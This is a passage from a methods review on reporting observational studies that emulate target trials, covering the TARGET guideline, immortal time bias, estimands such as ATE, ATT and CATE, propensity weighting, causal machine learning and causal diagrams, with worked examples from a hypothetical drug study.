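*Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* (Hansford, Cashin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 trial emulations. Only 58% fully reported how they emulated the trial, and only 44% described both the trial and the emulation. The 43 studies that followed a guideline, usually STROBE, reported the emulation no better than the others. Reporting is probably worse in other observational studies, because the 200 reviewed here at least set out to emulate a trial. In an earlier assessment of 77 observational studies of interventions, which the review cites, only two specified every component of a target trial, even implicitly.

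The same group led the development of TARGET, which Cashin, Hansford and colleagues (2025) present in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. They drew 44 candidate items from the review and put them to 18 experts in two survey rounds, a far smaller survey than the one for CONSORT 2025. Eighteen panellists then met for three days in June 2024, and 108 people piloted the draft. *JAMA* and *The BMJ* published the statement in September 2025.

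Many of the 21 items are familiar from CONSORT and STROBE, such as the data sources (item 5), the number of people at each stage (item 8) and missing data (item 11). Items 6 and 7 are different because authors use them to specify the target trial (6a to 6h) and explain how they carried out each part with their data (7a to 7h). Items 6a to 6f define the causal estimand, 6g covers the identifying assumptions and 6h covers the analysis. The drug study's author might fill in items 6 and 7 as follows, with a few details added to the example.

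| Part | The target trial (item 6) | The hospital records (item 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a. Eligibility | Adults with a new diagnosis who have never taken the drug | A first diagnosis code, and no prescription for the drug in the previous two years |
| b. Treatment strategies | Start the drug within 30 days of diagnosis and take one tablet a day until day 90, or receive standard care without the drug | Prescription and refill dates for the drug; patients without a prescription count as receiving standard care |
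| c. Assignment | Chance decides, and patients know their strategy | At diagnosis every patient's record fits both strategies, so each patient enters the analysis under both |
| d. Follow-up | From assignment until death or day 90 | From diagnosis until death or day 90 |
| e. Outcome | Death from any cause | A death in the national register |
| f. Causal contrast | The difference in 90-day risk if everyone followed one strategy or the other | The same difference |
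| g. Identifying assumptions | Given severity and kidney function, patients who abandon their strategy have the same prognosis as those who keep to it | As in the trial; also, among patients of the same severity, age and kidney function, doctors' prescribing is unrelated to prognosis |
| h. Analysis | Compare the risks, with weights to make up for patients who abandon their strategy | As in the trial, with adjustment for severity, age and kidney function at diagnosis, plus sensitivity analyses |

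A reader can find imperfections in the imitation by comparing the two columns. In row a, for example, a patient who got the drug from a private clinic last year would wrongly count as new to it. Cashin and colleagues ask authors to describe such imperfections and, under item 16, to return to them as limitations.

*Combination finerenone and empagliflozin for chronic kidney disease with type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 study that follows TARGET, shows how specific these entries can be. Its target trial is modelled on a real trial, CONFIDENCE. The eligibility criteria include numerical limits for kidney function and blood potassium, and the second column names the diagnosis codes and laboratory records the researchers used to apply the criteria.

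### Why the start of follow-up matters

Suppose now that the drug has no effect, and consider 1,000 patients with severe disease. In the first 30 days after diagnosis, 200 of them die, before anyone has received the drug. On day 30, doctors give it to 400 of the 800 survivors, chosen at random. By day 90, a quarter of the treated survivors and a quarter of the untreated survivors have died.

An analyst classifies patients by whether they ever took the drug and counts deaths from diagnosis. In the treated group 100 of 400 patients died (25%), and in the untreated group 300 of 600 died (50%), because the untreated group includes all 200 early deaths. The drug seems to halve mortality although it does nothing. Epidemiologists call the first 30 days immortal time, because no patient in the treated group could have died during them. Adjusting for confounders would not help, because doctors chose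 whom to treat at random and so there is no confounding.

An author who fills in items 6d and 7d carefully will probably notice the problem. In a trial, patients become eligible, are assigned to a group and start follow-up at nearly the same moment, called time zero. The analyst here started follow-up at diagnosis but assigned patients to groups using information from day 30.

One solution is to start follow-up on day 30 and compare the 400 treated survivors with the 400 untreated ones. The risk is then 25% in both groups, but this applies only to patients who have survived for a month. To keep diagnosis as time zero, the analyst can use the clone-censor-weight method from row c of the table:

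1. Enter each of the 1,000 patients twice, once under each strategy, so that the 200 early deaths count under both.
2. On day 30, stop following the copies that no longer match their strategy. These are the 400 surviving "drug" copies of patients who didn't get the drug and the 400 surviving "no drug" copies of patients who did.
3. Count each of the remaining 400 copies under each strategy double, to stand in for those removed.

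Each strategy then has 200 early deaths and 100 × 2 later ones, a risk of 40%, the true risk for these patients. In real data the weights come from a model of who departs from each strategy and why. They work only if the records contain the reasons, so the method removes immortal time but adds another exchangeability assumption.

The bias can be just as large in practice. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that included immortal time and gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that the outcome occurred at little more than half the rate with the treatment. When the researchers emulated the design of an existing trial, they got 1.12, which was compatible with the trial's result. *Target trial emulation to evaluate the effect of immune-related adverse events* covers patients with bladder and urinary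 tract cancer that had spread. Those who developed immune side effects from their treatment had seemed to do better, but patients have to live long enough to develop a side effect, and the association was no longer significant once the researchers avoided this immortal time.

Calling a study an emulation doesn't prevent this mistake. *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Ren, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 emulations published in leading clinical journals between 2017 and 2023, before TARGET. Of these, 15.2% inappropriately used information from after the start of follow-up to decide who was eligible.

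### What exactly was the treatment?

The drug study defines treatment as "any recorded prescription", which puts consistency in doubt because the result depends on how many patients finish the course. Suppose half of the 3,200 treated patients with severe disease finished the course and 25% of them died, while the other half stopped after two days and 35% died. The overall death rate is then 30%, as in the original table, which is 10 percentage points below the 40% among untreated patients. In another hospital where 90% of patients finish the course, the same drug would give a death rate of 26% and a difference of 14 points, assuming that patients who stop early have the same prognosis as the others, which is doubtful. Neither difference is the effect of finishing the course, because both include patients who stopped early.

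Under item 6b, authors describe each strategy in enough detail for someone to carry it out. The description may include the dose, frequency and duration, the rules for starting and stopping, and the other treatments patients may take. Authors who compare a drug with "usual care" have to say what usual care is. *Best (but oft forgotten) practices*, a 2026 article on nutrition research, points out that trialists settle these details before they enrol anyone, while researchers with observational data seem to give them less thought.

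Hansford and colleagues found many gaps of this kind in the 200 studies, which compared 435 treatment strategies. The studies reported the type of treatment for 96% of the strategies, but the dose for only 19% and the duration for 13%. These percentages overstate the problem, because surgery and "no treatment" have no dose. But even if every reported dose were for one of the 228 drug strategies, the studies would have reported a dose for only 36% of them.

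Authors stated exchangeability as an assumption in 79% of studies, positivity in 14% and consistency in 7%. TARGET may do little to change this. Under item 7g, authors describe their assumptions, "including assumptions regarding baseline confounding", which most of them already mention. The statement's glossary includes positivity and well-defined treatments among its examples, but no item names them. An extension for causal machine learning should name all three assumptions.

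A study can follow the TARGET format without defining a treatment. *Clinical Impact of NOTCH3 Variant Location After First Stroke in CADASIL* (2026) concerns an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels, caused by variants in the NOTCH3 gene. Its table lists the treatment strategy, for both the trial and the emulation, as "Change the NOTCH3 mutation". Nobody could carry this out from the description, and it matters whether the change would happen before birth or after the first stroke. Follow-up starts at the first stroke, after patients have lived with their variant for decades, and the variant may have influenced when that stroke occurred. The table also describes assignment as "Randomized" in the observational column, and lists adjustment for age, sex and other confounders under SUTVA, although this adjustment concerns exchangeability. Because the paper reports these entries,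 readers can see what is wrong with them.

### Assumptions for each effect, and whether to believe them

Authors following item 7g state their assumptions separately for each causal estimand, because different effects need different assumptions. In the drug study, estimating the intention-to-treat effect (the effect of being assigned a strategy) requires assuming that doctors' initial prescribing was unrelated to prognosis among similar patients, and that no patients dropped out of the records for reasons related to prognosis. Estimating the per-protocol effect (the effect of following the strategy throughout) also requires an assumption about why patients stop taking the drug. If patients who feel worse tend to give it up, those who continue will look healthier than the whole group would have if everyone had continued.

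Many authors don't make clear which effect they mean. Ren and colleagues report that 106 of 161 studies described an intention-to-treat analysis for the target trial, while the emulation often used a per-protocol approach. Authors who complete items 6f and 7f side by side would easily notice this kind of mismatch. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (2026) rated 53 trials and observational studies cited in diabetes guidelines and found that the causal contrast was among the worst-reported components.

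In the explanation of item 7g, Cashin and colleagues also ask authors to describe and justify their choice of baseline variables. Only 39% of studies in the 2023 review reported how they had selected theirs. TARGET does not require a DAG, a diagram of which variables the authors think affect which. *Causal inference methods for evaluating comparative effectiveness* (Haugegaard and Christensen, 2026), which walks through an emulation in ten steps, says that TARGET recommends justifying covariates "often via a causality diagram", but the diagram is the paper's own addition. The finerenone study did show its causal assumptions in a supplementary figure. An author who wrote only "we chose variables that earlier studies adjusted for" could claim to have met the item, but readers would learn little about why doctors prescribed the drug.

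Authors describe their sensitivity analyses under item 7h and report all of the results under item 14, which makes it harder to publish only the analyses that agree. But item 7h covers "any additional analyses conducted", so, as with STROBE, authors who did none have nothing to report.

Sensitivity analyses differ in whether they address unmeasured confounding. In the 2023 review, 131 of the 200 studies reported a sensitivity analysis for their statistical or causal assumptions. The most common kind, in 42 studies, was a different method of adjusting for confounders, such as weighting instead of regression. If both methods adjust for the same variables, comparing them cannot reveal a confounder missing from the records. At most 38 studies used negative controls, which are comparisons where the treatment should have no effect, or E-values, which express how strong an unmeasured confounder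 would have to be to explain the result. Among the emulations Ren and colleagues examined, 78.1% included sensitivity analyses but only 30.8% used statistical methods to assess unmeasured confounding.

Item 16 requires authors to discuss how plausible their assumptions are, including the absence of unmeasured confounding at baseline, in light of the sensitivity analyses. In the drug study, this might read: "We assumed that prescribing was unrelated to prognosis among patients of the same severity, age and kidney function. This is doubtful, because doctors may avoid the drug in frail patients and our records don't include frailty. If they do, the drug looks better than it is." An author following STROBE's item on limitations could write the same paragraph, but under TARGET the reader can compare it with the assumptions listed under item 7g and see any that the author has not defended. Only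 37% of the studies in the 2023 review listed potential unmeasured confounders.

None of these surveys shows whether TARGET improves reporting. The concordance review covered studies published up to October 2025, a month after the statement appeared, and none of those studies had used it.

### Causes that no trial could assign

Cashin and colleagues limit TARGET to observational studies that explicitly emulate a trial in which researchers randomise individuals to parallel groups, and that adjust for confounders measured at baseline. This excludes studies of policies that whole hospitals adopt. It also excludes analyses with an instrumental variable, which affects who gets the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome (distance to a specialist hospital may be an example). These analyses rest on different assumptions, which their authors would have to report. The statement's developers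 expect to add extensions as more researchers use the framework. More basically, TARGET doesn't cover papers that make a causal claim from a plain regression without mentioning a target trial.

Some researchers will object that many causes don't fit the form of a trial, because nobody can assign people a gene, a childhood or a 20-kilogram weight gain. The concordance review excluded behavioural, lifestyle and policy interventions partly because they are hard to standardise. Ren and colleagues found studies that emulated trials of exposures nobody can modify, which they regard as misuse of the framework.

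The usual reply is that the trial only has to be conceivable. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) states that randomly assigning people to attend services is neither feasible nor ethical, but still uses the trial specification to structure its question. It adds sensitivity analyses because it can't guarantee its assumptions. The reply seems right for religious attendance, since one can say how often people would attend and for how long, and the same is true of smoking.

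The trial framework works less well for a gene variant that people have from conception. A geneticist could fairly respond that the location of a NOTCH3 variant may affect how the disease progresses, whether or not anyone can change it. Hansford and colleagues themselves write that the framework is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid causal estimates. So a general standard should not require every causal question to take the form of a trial, but authors who can't describe an intervention should say what contrast they mean. Often their question will turn out to be about prognosis, such as which patients decline faster, and they can then report the study as descriptive or predictive.

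Parts of the framework can be useful even when the treatment can't be assigned. No one would randomise patients to immune side effects, but the cancer researchers still corrected their result by asking when follow-up should start. The approach has limits, however. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (2025) discusses whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens life. Winners must live long enough to win, so the obvious remedy is to start follow-up when a scientist publishes the discovery and classify scientists by whether they have won by then. No scientist has, so the treated group is empty.

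### The causal roadmap

Dang, Gruber and colleagues (2023) offer a wider framework in *A causal roadmap for generating high-quality real-world evidence*. It applies to any study that uses routinely collected data, from randomised trials to purely observational analyses. It has seven steps:

1. Define the causal question and estimand, and specify a causal model of how the data came about.
2. Consider what the data contain and how they measure each variable.
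3. Assess whether the data and the model can answer the question.
4. Define the statistical estimand, which is the quantity that the data can supply.
5. Choose a statistical model and estimator.
6. Specify a procedure for sensitivity analysis.
7. Compare alternative study designs.

Dang and colleagues describe the roadmap as compatible with target trial emulation, and an author could use the first six items of the table to complete part of step 1. The main difference is that TARGET lists what to report at the end, while the roadmap guides the study's design, though Dang and colleagues also want all the steps reported.

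Step 4 is missing from TARGET. The statistical estimand is what the analysis would give with unlimited data, and the causal estimand is what the researchers want to know. Dang and colleagues call the difference the causal gap. In the drug study, comparing patients within each severity group showed a risk of death 4.6 points lower with the drug. Suppose that figure would hold in millions of records, but a trial in the same patients would show a reduction of only 2 points because doctors kept the drug from frail patients. The causal gap would then be 2.6 points. Readers can't know the size of the gap, but if a paper reports both estimands, they can see which assumptions would make it zero.

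The roadmap also allows researchers to stop short of a causal estimate. If a key variable that affects both treatment and outcome is missing, Dang and colleagues write that researchers generally can't identify the effect without measuring that variable or making further assumptions. They may have to change the question, collect new data or report only an association. Dang and colleagues also want researchers to choose the sensitivity analysis before they see the result, since experts who already know the estimate may be tempted to judge a damaging amount of bias implausible. TARGET's item 18, on registering the protocol, would help readers check this, but only 16.9% of the emulations surveyed by Ren and colleagues reported registering one in advance.

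Fewer people contributed to the roadmap than to a consensus guideline. It has no numbered checklist that went through a survey and a pilot, and its extended version came from a meeting in Washington in November 2022. It also requires much more of authors, including simulations when they are choosing among several estimators or designs. TARGET is the better base for a reporting standard, with the causal model and the statistical estimand added from the roadmap.

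### Which items suit causal machine learning

Most of TARGET applies to causal machine learning unchanged. The items on eligibility, treatment strategies, assignment, follow-up and outcomes (6a to 6e and 7a to 7e) concern decisions that researchers make before they train a model. The items on data sources, participant numbers, length of follow-up and missing data also apply unchanged, as does the discussion of plausibility in item 16.

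Time zero arguably matters more with these methods, because they look for differences between patients. Suppose the example of the useless drug also includes 1,000 patients with mild disease. Forty die in the first 30 days, doctors give the drug to 480 of the 960 survivors at random, and 5% of the survivors die by day 90. In the faulty analysis, 24 of 480 treated patients die (5%) and 64 of 520 untreated ones (12.3%), an apparent benefit of about 7 percentage points, compared with 25 points among severe patients. An algorithm trained on these records would estimate the largest benefit in severe disease, although the drug has no effect in either group. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups*, a simulation study with an application to colon cancer, likewise concludes that the bias needs particular care when early death and the chance of treatment differ between the groups under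 study.

Item 7g carries over in principle, but authors will find it harder to meet. An author can justify each of three variables, but with 5,000 diagnosis codes can only justify the rule for including them, such as "all codes recorded in the year before diagnosis". The time limit in that rule is essential, because an algorithm can't distinguish a confounder from a consequence of the treatment. The table of baseline characteristics under item 9 is also little help in judging positivity when it lists thousands of variables.

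The items on the causal contrast (6f and 7f) and the effect estimates (13) need additions when a study estimates a separate effect for each kind of patient instead of one average. Item 13 covers an estimate and its precision for each contrast, which is simple for two strategies and one outcome. When a model returns 10,000 individual estimates, researchers need some rule for choosing which to report.

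Item 7h needs the most work. Cashin and colleagues ask authors to describe all the models they used, including the functional form of the variables, such as whether age enters as a straight line or a curve. A causal forest has no such form to report. An author might think that "we used a causal forest with the default settings" is enough, but readers would not learn how the author tuned the forest, or whether the same patients were used both to train the nuisance models and to estimate the effect. Step 5 of Dang and colleagues' roadmap comes closer to what is needed, because researchers specify in advance every algorithm they will consider and a fixed procedure for choosing between them, such as testing on held-out data.

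## Naming the quantity being estimated

The protocol of a target trial specifies who is eligible, which treatments the researchers compare and when follow-up ends. The analyst still has to choose which of several groups of patients to average the drug's effect over. Trialists can usually ignore this choice because their treated patients are a random sample of everyone in the trial. This makes the common averages identical in expectation, as *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) points out. In the drug study, the averages range from 2.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

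### Several effects of one drug

The individual treatment effect is the difference between one patient's two potential outcomes:

Y(1) − Y(0)

Death counts as 1 and survival as 0, so the effect is −1 for a patient whom the drug saves, +1 for a patient whom it kills and 0 for everyone else. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug, so researchers estimate averages. Below, E stands for "average" and X for the characteristics researchers use to group people.

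ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The average treatment effect (ATE) covers the whole population, the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers those who took the drug, and the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) covers people who share the characteristics x. Replacing A = 1 with A = 0 in the definition of the ATT gives the average effect among the untreated.

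If the identifying assumptions hold within each severity group in the drug study, the CATE is −10 percentage points for severe patients (30% minus 40%) and −1 point for mild ones (4% minus 5%). The other effects are weighted averages of these two.

| Effect | Patients | Share severe | Calculation | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | All 10,000 | 40% | 0.40 × −10 + 0.60 × −1 | −4.6 |
| ATT | 4,400 treated | 73% | 0.727 × −10 + 0.273 × −1 | −7.5 |
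| Among the untreated | 5,600 untreated | 14% | 0.143 × −10 + 0.857 × −1 | −2.3 |

The right quantity to estimate depends on the decision. IQSS's *Planning the Analysis*, a guide from a social science institute at Harvard, describes the ATT as the effect of withholding a treatment from people who would otherwise get it, and the effect among the untreated as the effect of extending it to people who otherwise would not. Withdrawing the hypothetical drug would lead to 332 more deaths among the 4,400 people who took it, while extending it to the other 5,600 would prevent 128.

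Suppose two teams analyse these records. One reports that the drug lowers mortality by 4.6 points and the other reports 7.5, and both call this "the effect of the drug". Both are right, but about different patients, and a reader would probably conclude that one team adjusted badly for confounding. Naming the ATT is not quite enough either, because it depends on which patients get the drug. If doctors in another hospital group with identical patients gave the drug to 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, the ATT there would be −2.3 points, although the drug works in the same way.

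The gap can be as wide in real data. *Single-stage open window thoracostomy with simultaneous muscle flap transposition* compares two surgical approaches to chronic infection around the lung and estimates an ATT of 0.38 and an ATE of 0.63. The surgeons had chosen the ATT in advance and treated the ATE as exploratory, because the two groups of patients overlapped little. The confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the difference, but a reader who saw only one unlabeled estimate could not know which quantity it estimated.

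### A CATE is still an average

A conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is an average over people who share the same recorded characteristics. It can differ from the effect on an individual patient, which is what interests doctors most. The table shows two invented populations of 100 severe patients.

| Patients who would | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without the drug | 60 | 30 |
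| Die with or without the drug | 30 | 0 |
| Survive only with the drug | 10 | 40 |
| Survive only without the drug | 0 | 30 |
| **Deaths if all take it** | 30 | 30 |
| **Deaths if none take it** | 40 | 40 |

The CATE is −10 points in both populations, but the drug kills nobody in A and 30 people in B. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish them, because in both populations the death rate is 30% with the drug and 40% without it. *What's the Harm?* (2022) explains that, in general, data can bound the share of people a treatment harms but cannot identify it. Here the share lies between 0 and 30%. According to *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), treatments reach such bounds only in extreme cases. Population B does look extreme, since everyone who dies on the drug would have lived without it, but the reasons for expecting something closer to A come from pharmacology,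 not the death rates.

An author who writes that the drug harms no one is therefore making a further assumption. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Average Effects*, show that the benefits and harms behind a CATE can be separated if the treatment moves outcomes in only one direction among people with the same characteristics. They also describe a treatment that raises a score by one point on average, with a standard deviation of one point in individual gains. About 16% of people would score lower if they took it.

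Machine learning terminology obscures the difference between a person's own treatment effect and the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). *Causality Learning* (2020) defines the "individual treatment effect" as E[Y(1) | X] − E[Y(0) | X], which is the CATE. Vegetabile (2021) objects to this usage in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)* and gives an example in which an unmeasured characteristic changes how people respond, so a person's own effect can have the opposite sign from the average for people with the same X.

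The looser usage has some merit. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) call their estimates "patient-level" and use so many characteristics that each patient's combination is usually unique. They acknowledge that nobody can hope to get the true effect right for every patient. They aim to recommend treatments that improve average outcomes, and the CATE is the right quantity for that, though it can't support a promise to an individual patient that the drug will help.

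### The same patient can have several CATEs

The CATE also depends on which characteristics the researchers use. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 severe patients have failing kidneys and that doctors ignore this when prescribing, so severity is still the only confounder. Among these 1,000, the risk of death is 60% with the drug and 52% without it. Among the other 3,000, it is 20% with the drug and 36% without it.

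A severe patient with failing kidneys now has a CATE of −10 points given severity alone and +8 points given severity and kidney function. Both are correct, but a doctor would prescribe the drug based on the first and not the second. The ATE is still −4.6 points, because regrouping the same people doesn't change the average over all of them.

Two articles that both report "the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) in severe disease" may disagree only because one hospital records kidney function and the other does not. Readers need the list of characteristics that define the patient groups, which need not match the list of confounders. If doctors considered kidney function when choosing a treatment, the analysts would have to adjust for it, but they could still report the effect by severity alone. When a causal forest uses 5,000 diagnosis codes both to adjust for confounding and to define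 the groups, each estimate is of the average effect among patients who match on all 5,000 codes, and usually only one such patient exists.

### The regulators' five attributes

Drug regulators have a standard way of defining an estimand, set out in the addendum E9(R1). The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common guidelines, adopted it in 2019. The US regulator, the FDA, issued it as guidance in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The addendum mainly concerns randomised trials but describes its principles as applicable to observational studies too. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2023) summarises the definition as five attributes.

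| Attribute | Entry for the drug study | With observational data |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | One tablet a day until day 90, or standard care | Carries over, but doctors vary the dose and duration |
| Population | Adults with a new diagnosis | Carries over, but authors must add whether they average over all of them, the treated or a reweighted group |
| Variable | Death by day 90 | Carries over if the records contain it |
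| Intercurrent events | Stopping the drug early | Carries over only if the records contain them |
| Summary measure | Difference in risk | Carries over unchanged |

How much the drug's effect varies between patients depends on the summary measure. The effect is ten times larger in severe patients when measured as a difference in risk (−10 against −1), but almost the same in both groups when measured as a ratio of risks (0.75 against 0.80). Researchers who say that an effect varies between patients therefore have to say on which scale.

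Intercurrent events are events after the start of treatment that affect what the outcome means, or whether it exists at all. The addendum lists five strategies for them. For patients who stop the drug early, they would be:

- **Treatment policy:** count every death by day 90, whether or not the patient stopped.
- **Hypothetical:** estimate the risk of death if nobody had stopped.
- **Composite variable:** count stopping because of side effects as a bad outcome, along with death.
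- **While on treatment:** count only deaths that occur before the patient stops.
- **Principal stratum:** estimate the effect among patients who would keep taking the drug if they were given it.

Readers can easily mistake one estimand for another. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of baricitinib for eczema that included every randomised patient in the analysis, which suggests that it estimated the effect in everyday practice. But the trialists treated data as missing after patients stopped treatment or used rescue therapy, and filled the gaps with a statistical model. The result therefore applied to a hypothetical setting in which nobody did either. The ICH E9(R1) addendum also warns that regulators may have little use for a scenario in which patients continue treatment despite adverse reactions.

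Observational researchers may not get to choose, because registries often don't record intercurrent events, as Kahan and colleagues note. In the drug study, a missing refill could mean that the patient stopped taking the drug or went to another pharmacy. Still, the attributes are a good starting point. Luijken, van Eekelen and colleagues applied them to three observational drug studies in *Tell me what you want, what you really really want*. There is also a precedent for extending them formally in *CRT-Estimands Framework* (2026), a consensus extension for trials that randomise whole groups, such as hospitals. An observational version would need to add the group over which researchers average the effect, and the characteristics that any CATE is conditioned on.

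### How an analysis can change the estimand

Analysts often adjust for confounding with the propensity score e, the probability of treatment. In the drug study, e is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. To estimate the ATE, the analyst weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they actually got, so each untreated severe patient counts five times.

*A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) expresses the possible targets in one formula, which for the drug study is

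effect = Σ h(l) × CATE(l) × Pr[L = l] ÷ Σ h(l) × Pr[L = l]

where h(l) is how much patients of severity l count. Setting h to 1 gives the ATE, e gives the ATT, and 1 − e gives the effect among the untreated. Setting h to e(1 − e) gives the effect in the "overlap population", in which patients count most when their chance of treatment is near 50%.

Now suppose doctors give the drug to 95% of severe patients instead of 80%, with the death rates unchanged. Only 200 severe patients go untreated, and each must count 20 times in an estimate of the ATE, so a few deaths among them could change the estimate substantially. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods under violations of the positivity assumption* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to avoid such large weights. One is trimming, which removes patients whose propensity score lies outside a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. Another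 is overlap weighting. The results of these methods differ widely.

| Method | Patients who count | Share severe | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting to the whole population | All 10,000 | 40% | −4.6 |
| Weighting to the treated | 5,000 treated | 76% | −7.8 |
| Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | 6,000 mild | 0% | −1.0 |
| One-to-one matching on severity | 200 severe and 1,200 mild pairs | 14% | −2.3 |
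| Overlap weights | All, reweighted | 17% | −2.5 |

None of these is wrong, but an author who trims the data and then reports only that "the drug lowers mortality by 1 point" hides the fact that the estimate excludes every severe patient, the group the drug helps most. A flexible machine learning model can make this worse, because the better it predicts doctors' choices, the more patients are trimmed. The choice of algorithm then partly determines which patients the result applies to.

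Matching changes the estimand in a less obvious way. According to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, it primarily estimates the ATT. In the original drug study, however, only 800 untreated severe patients are available to match with 3,200 treated ones, so one-to-one matching leaves out 2,400 treated patients and gives −4.6 points instead of the ATT of −7.5. Readers could detect this from a description of the patients before and after matching, but 64% of 92 ear, nose and throat studies reviewed in *Propensity score matching in otolaryngologic literature* gave no such summary statistics.

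The methods agree only if the treatment works equally well in everyone, as *Comparing g-computation, propensity score-based weighting, and targeted maximum likelihood estimation* confirmed for three kinds of weights in simulations. People who use causal machine learning to study how effects vary cannot reasonably assume equal effects.

### What the software prints

Estimands often go unnamed partly because statistical software doesn't report them clearly. Korf, Van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *Causal clarity in statistical software*, reviewed popular functions for causal analysis in R, SPSS, Stata and SAS, and found that the output generally gave no estimand or defined it only broadly. Stata users, for example, can choose the ATE or the ATT in a menu, but the results don't show which one they chose, so an author who copies the number into a manuscript a month later may not remember.

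Korf and colleagues wrote an R function, CarefullyCausal, to demonstrate an alternative. The first line of its output names the average treatment effect, with the formula and the adjustment variables. Further down, the output lists the causal assumptions in terms of the user's own variables. They applied the function to data on weight change after quitting smoking, and five estimators of this effect gave similar results, between 3.32 and 3.45.

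Automatic labels would help, but software can't supply the whole estimand. Korf and colleagues acknowledge that a function can't infer the target population or the timing of the exposure from its inputs. If an analyst deleted the severely ill patients before running the analysis, the software would presumably still label the result "Average Treatment Effect".

### How often authors state an estimand

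Even trialists, for whom regulators wrote the addendum, seldom state their estimands in journals. Kahan and colleagues cite a review of trials published in 2020, soon after the addendum appeared. It found that 98% of reports did not attempt to describe what the treatment effect represented, and in 54% of the trials readers could not work it out from the methods. Later reviews found similar problems. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* covers 73 trials published between October 2023 and January 2024. None described the estimand for the primary outcome, and the reviewers could infer all five attributes in only about half. *Investigating estimand considerations in adaptive trials* covers trials whose design can change partway through. Of its 146 articles, 141 did not state the primary estimand, and only three stated it in full.

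The best figure for observational research comes from *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020). It examined 234 health studies that used causal diagrams, and 48 of them (21%) reported an estimand. The share is probably lower in observational research generally, since anyone who draws a causal diagram is already thinking about causes. The count also includes statements that a study sought a "total" or "direct" effect, which don't tell the reader whether it estimated the ATE or the ATT.

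Planning documents may be somewhat better at specifying the estimand. Cassanelli, Andreis and colleagues, in *Estimand Framework in the Setting of Observational Studies*, reviewed 28 protocols written at their own company between 2021 and 2025. Only one formally used the estimand framework, but 14 contained the estimand's attributes, scattered across different sections. An author could assemble the estimand from such a protocol in a few minutes.

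### A draft checklist item

Kahan and colleagues want reporting guidelines to make the estimand mandatory, with all five attributes. For observational studies, including those that use causal machine learning, the item might read:

For each main causal result, state:

1. the treatments compared, the outcome and the length of follow-up;
2. the summary measure, such as a difference in risk;
3. the people over whom the effect is an average, with their number and characteristics after any trimming, matching or weighting;
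4. how the definition deals with events such as stopping or switching treatment;
5. for effects that vary between people, the characteristics that define each group;
6. any change from the planned estimand, and the reason for it.

The drug study could meet this requirement in two sentences: "We estimated how much the drug changed the 90-day risk of death among the 4,400 patients who started it, 73% of whom had severe disease, compared with the risk if none of them had started it. We counted all deaths, whether or not patients finished the course, and excluded no one."

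One objection is that researchers can't always fix the estimand in advance, because they don't yet know how well the groups overlap. *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) recommends that analysts choose a preferred estimand and, if overlap looks poor, estimate both the ATT and the effect in the overlap population. If the two differ, it recommends treating the overlap effect as the one the data can identify. Estimating both is sensible, and the sixth part of the item allows for it. Favoring the overlap effect when they differ is doubtful if effects vary. In the example with 95% of severe patients treated, the ATT estimate is −7.8 and the overlap estimate is −2.5, and both are correct. They differ because the drug does more for severe patients, which is no reason to abandon the ATT.

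Authors might also paste in a standard sentence without thinking about it. Korf and colleagues raise this worry about their own software but argue that a copied statement is still better than none. This defence is weak because a wrong statement misleads readers more than a missing one. The third part of the item should make copying harder, since it requires authors to count and describe their own patients.

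Clinicians may see the item as more jargon, but authors don't need to use the word "estimand" or give every operational detail. Kosmidis and colleagues did not require the word in their nursing review, provided the treatment, comparison, population, outcome and time horizon were clear. For a comparison of total and partial hip replacement after a fracture, *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* (2026) suggests describing the average effect of assignment to one or the other on revision surgery within two years, among eligible patients. Most surgeons would understand that. But the wording leaves out how to handle patients who die within the two years before having a revision, and many people who break a hip are old and frail.

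## Stating causal assumptions with a diagram

After the researchers in the drug study name the effect they want to estimate, they still have to persuade readers of exchangeability, which here means that adjusting for severity is enough. They can draw a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram of which variables they think affect which others. The DAG splits the exchangeability assumption into smaller claims about, for example, whether doctors considered frailty when they prescribed. A clinician can judge many of these claims.

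### How to read a DAG

In a DAG, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. *How to use directed acyclic graphs* (Feeney, Hartwig and Davies, 2025) defines an arrow to mean that, for at least one person in the population, changing the variable at its tail would change the variable at its head. An arrow doesn't show how large the effect is or whether it is helpful or harmful. The arrows can't form a loop, because nothing can affect its own past.

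A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Only open paths produce an association between the variables at their ends. Analysts adjust for a variable by comparing people who have the same value of it. Adjusting for a variable on a path can open or close the path, depending on the variable's position.

| Variable | Diagram | Before adjusting | After adjusting |
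|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Drug ← Severity → Death | Open, which biases the comparison | Closed |
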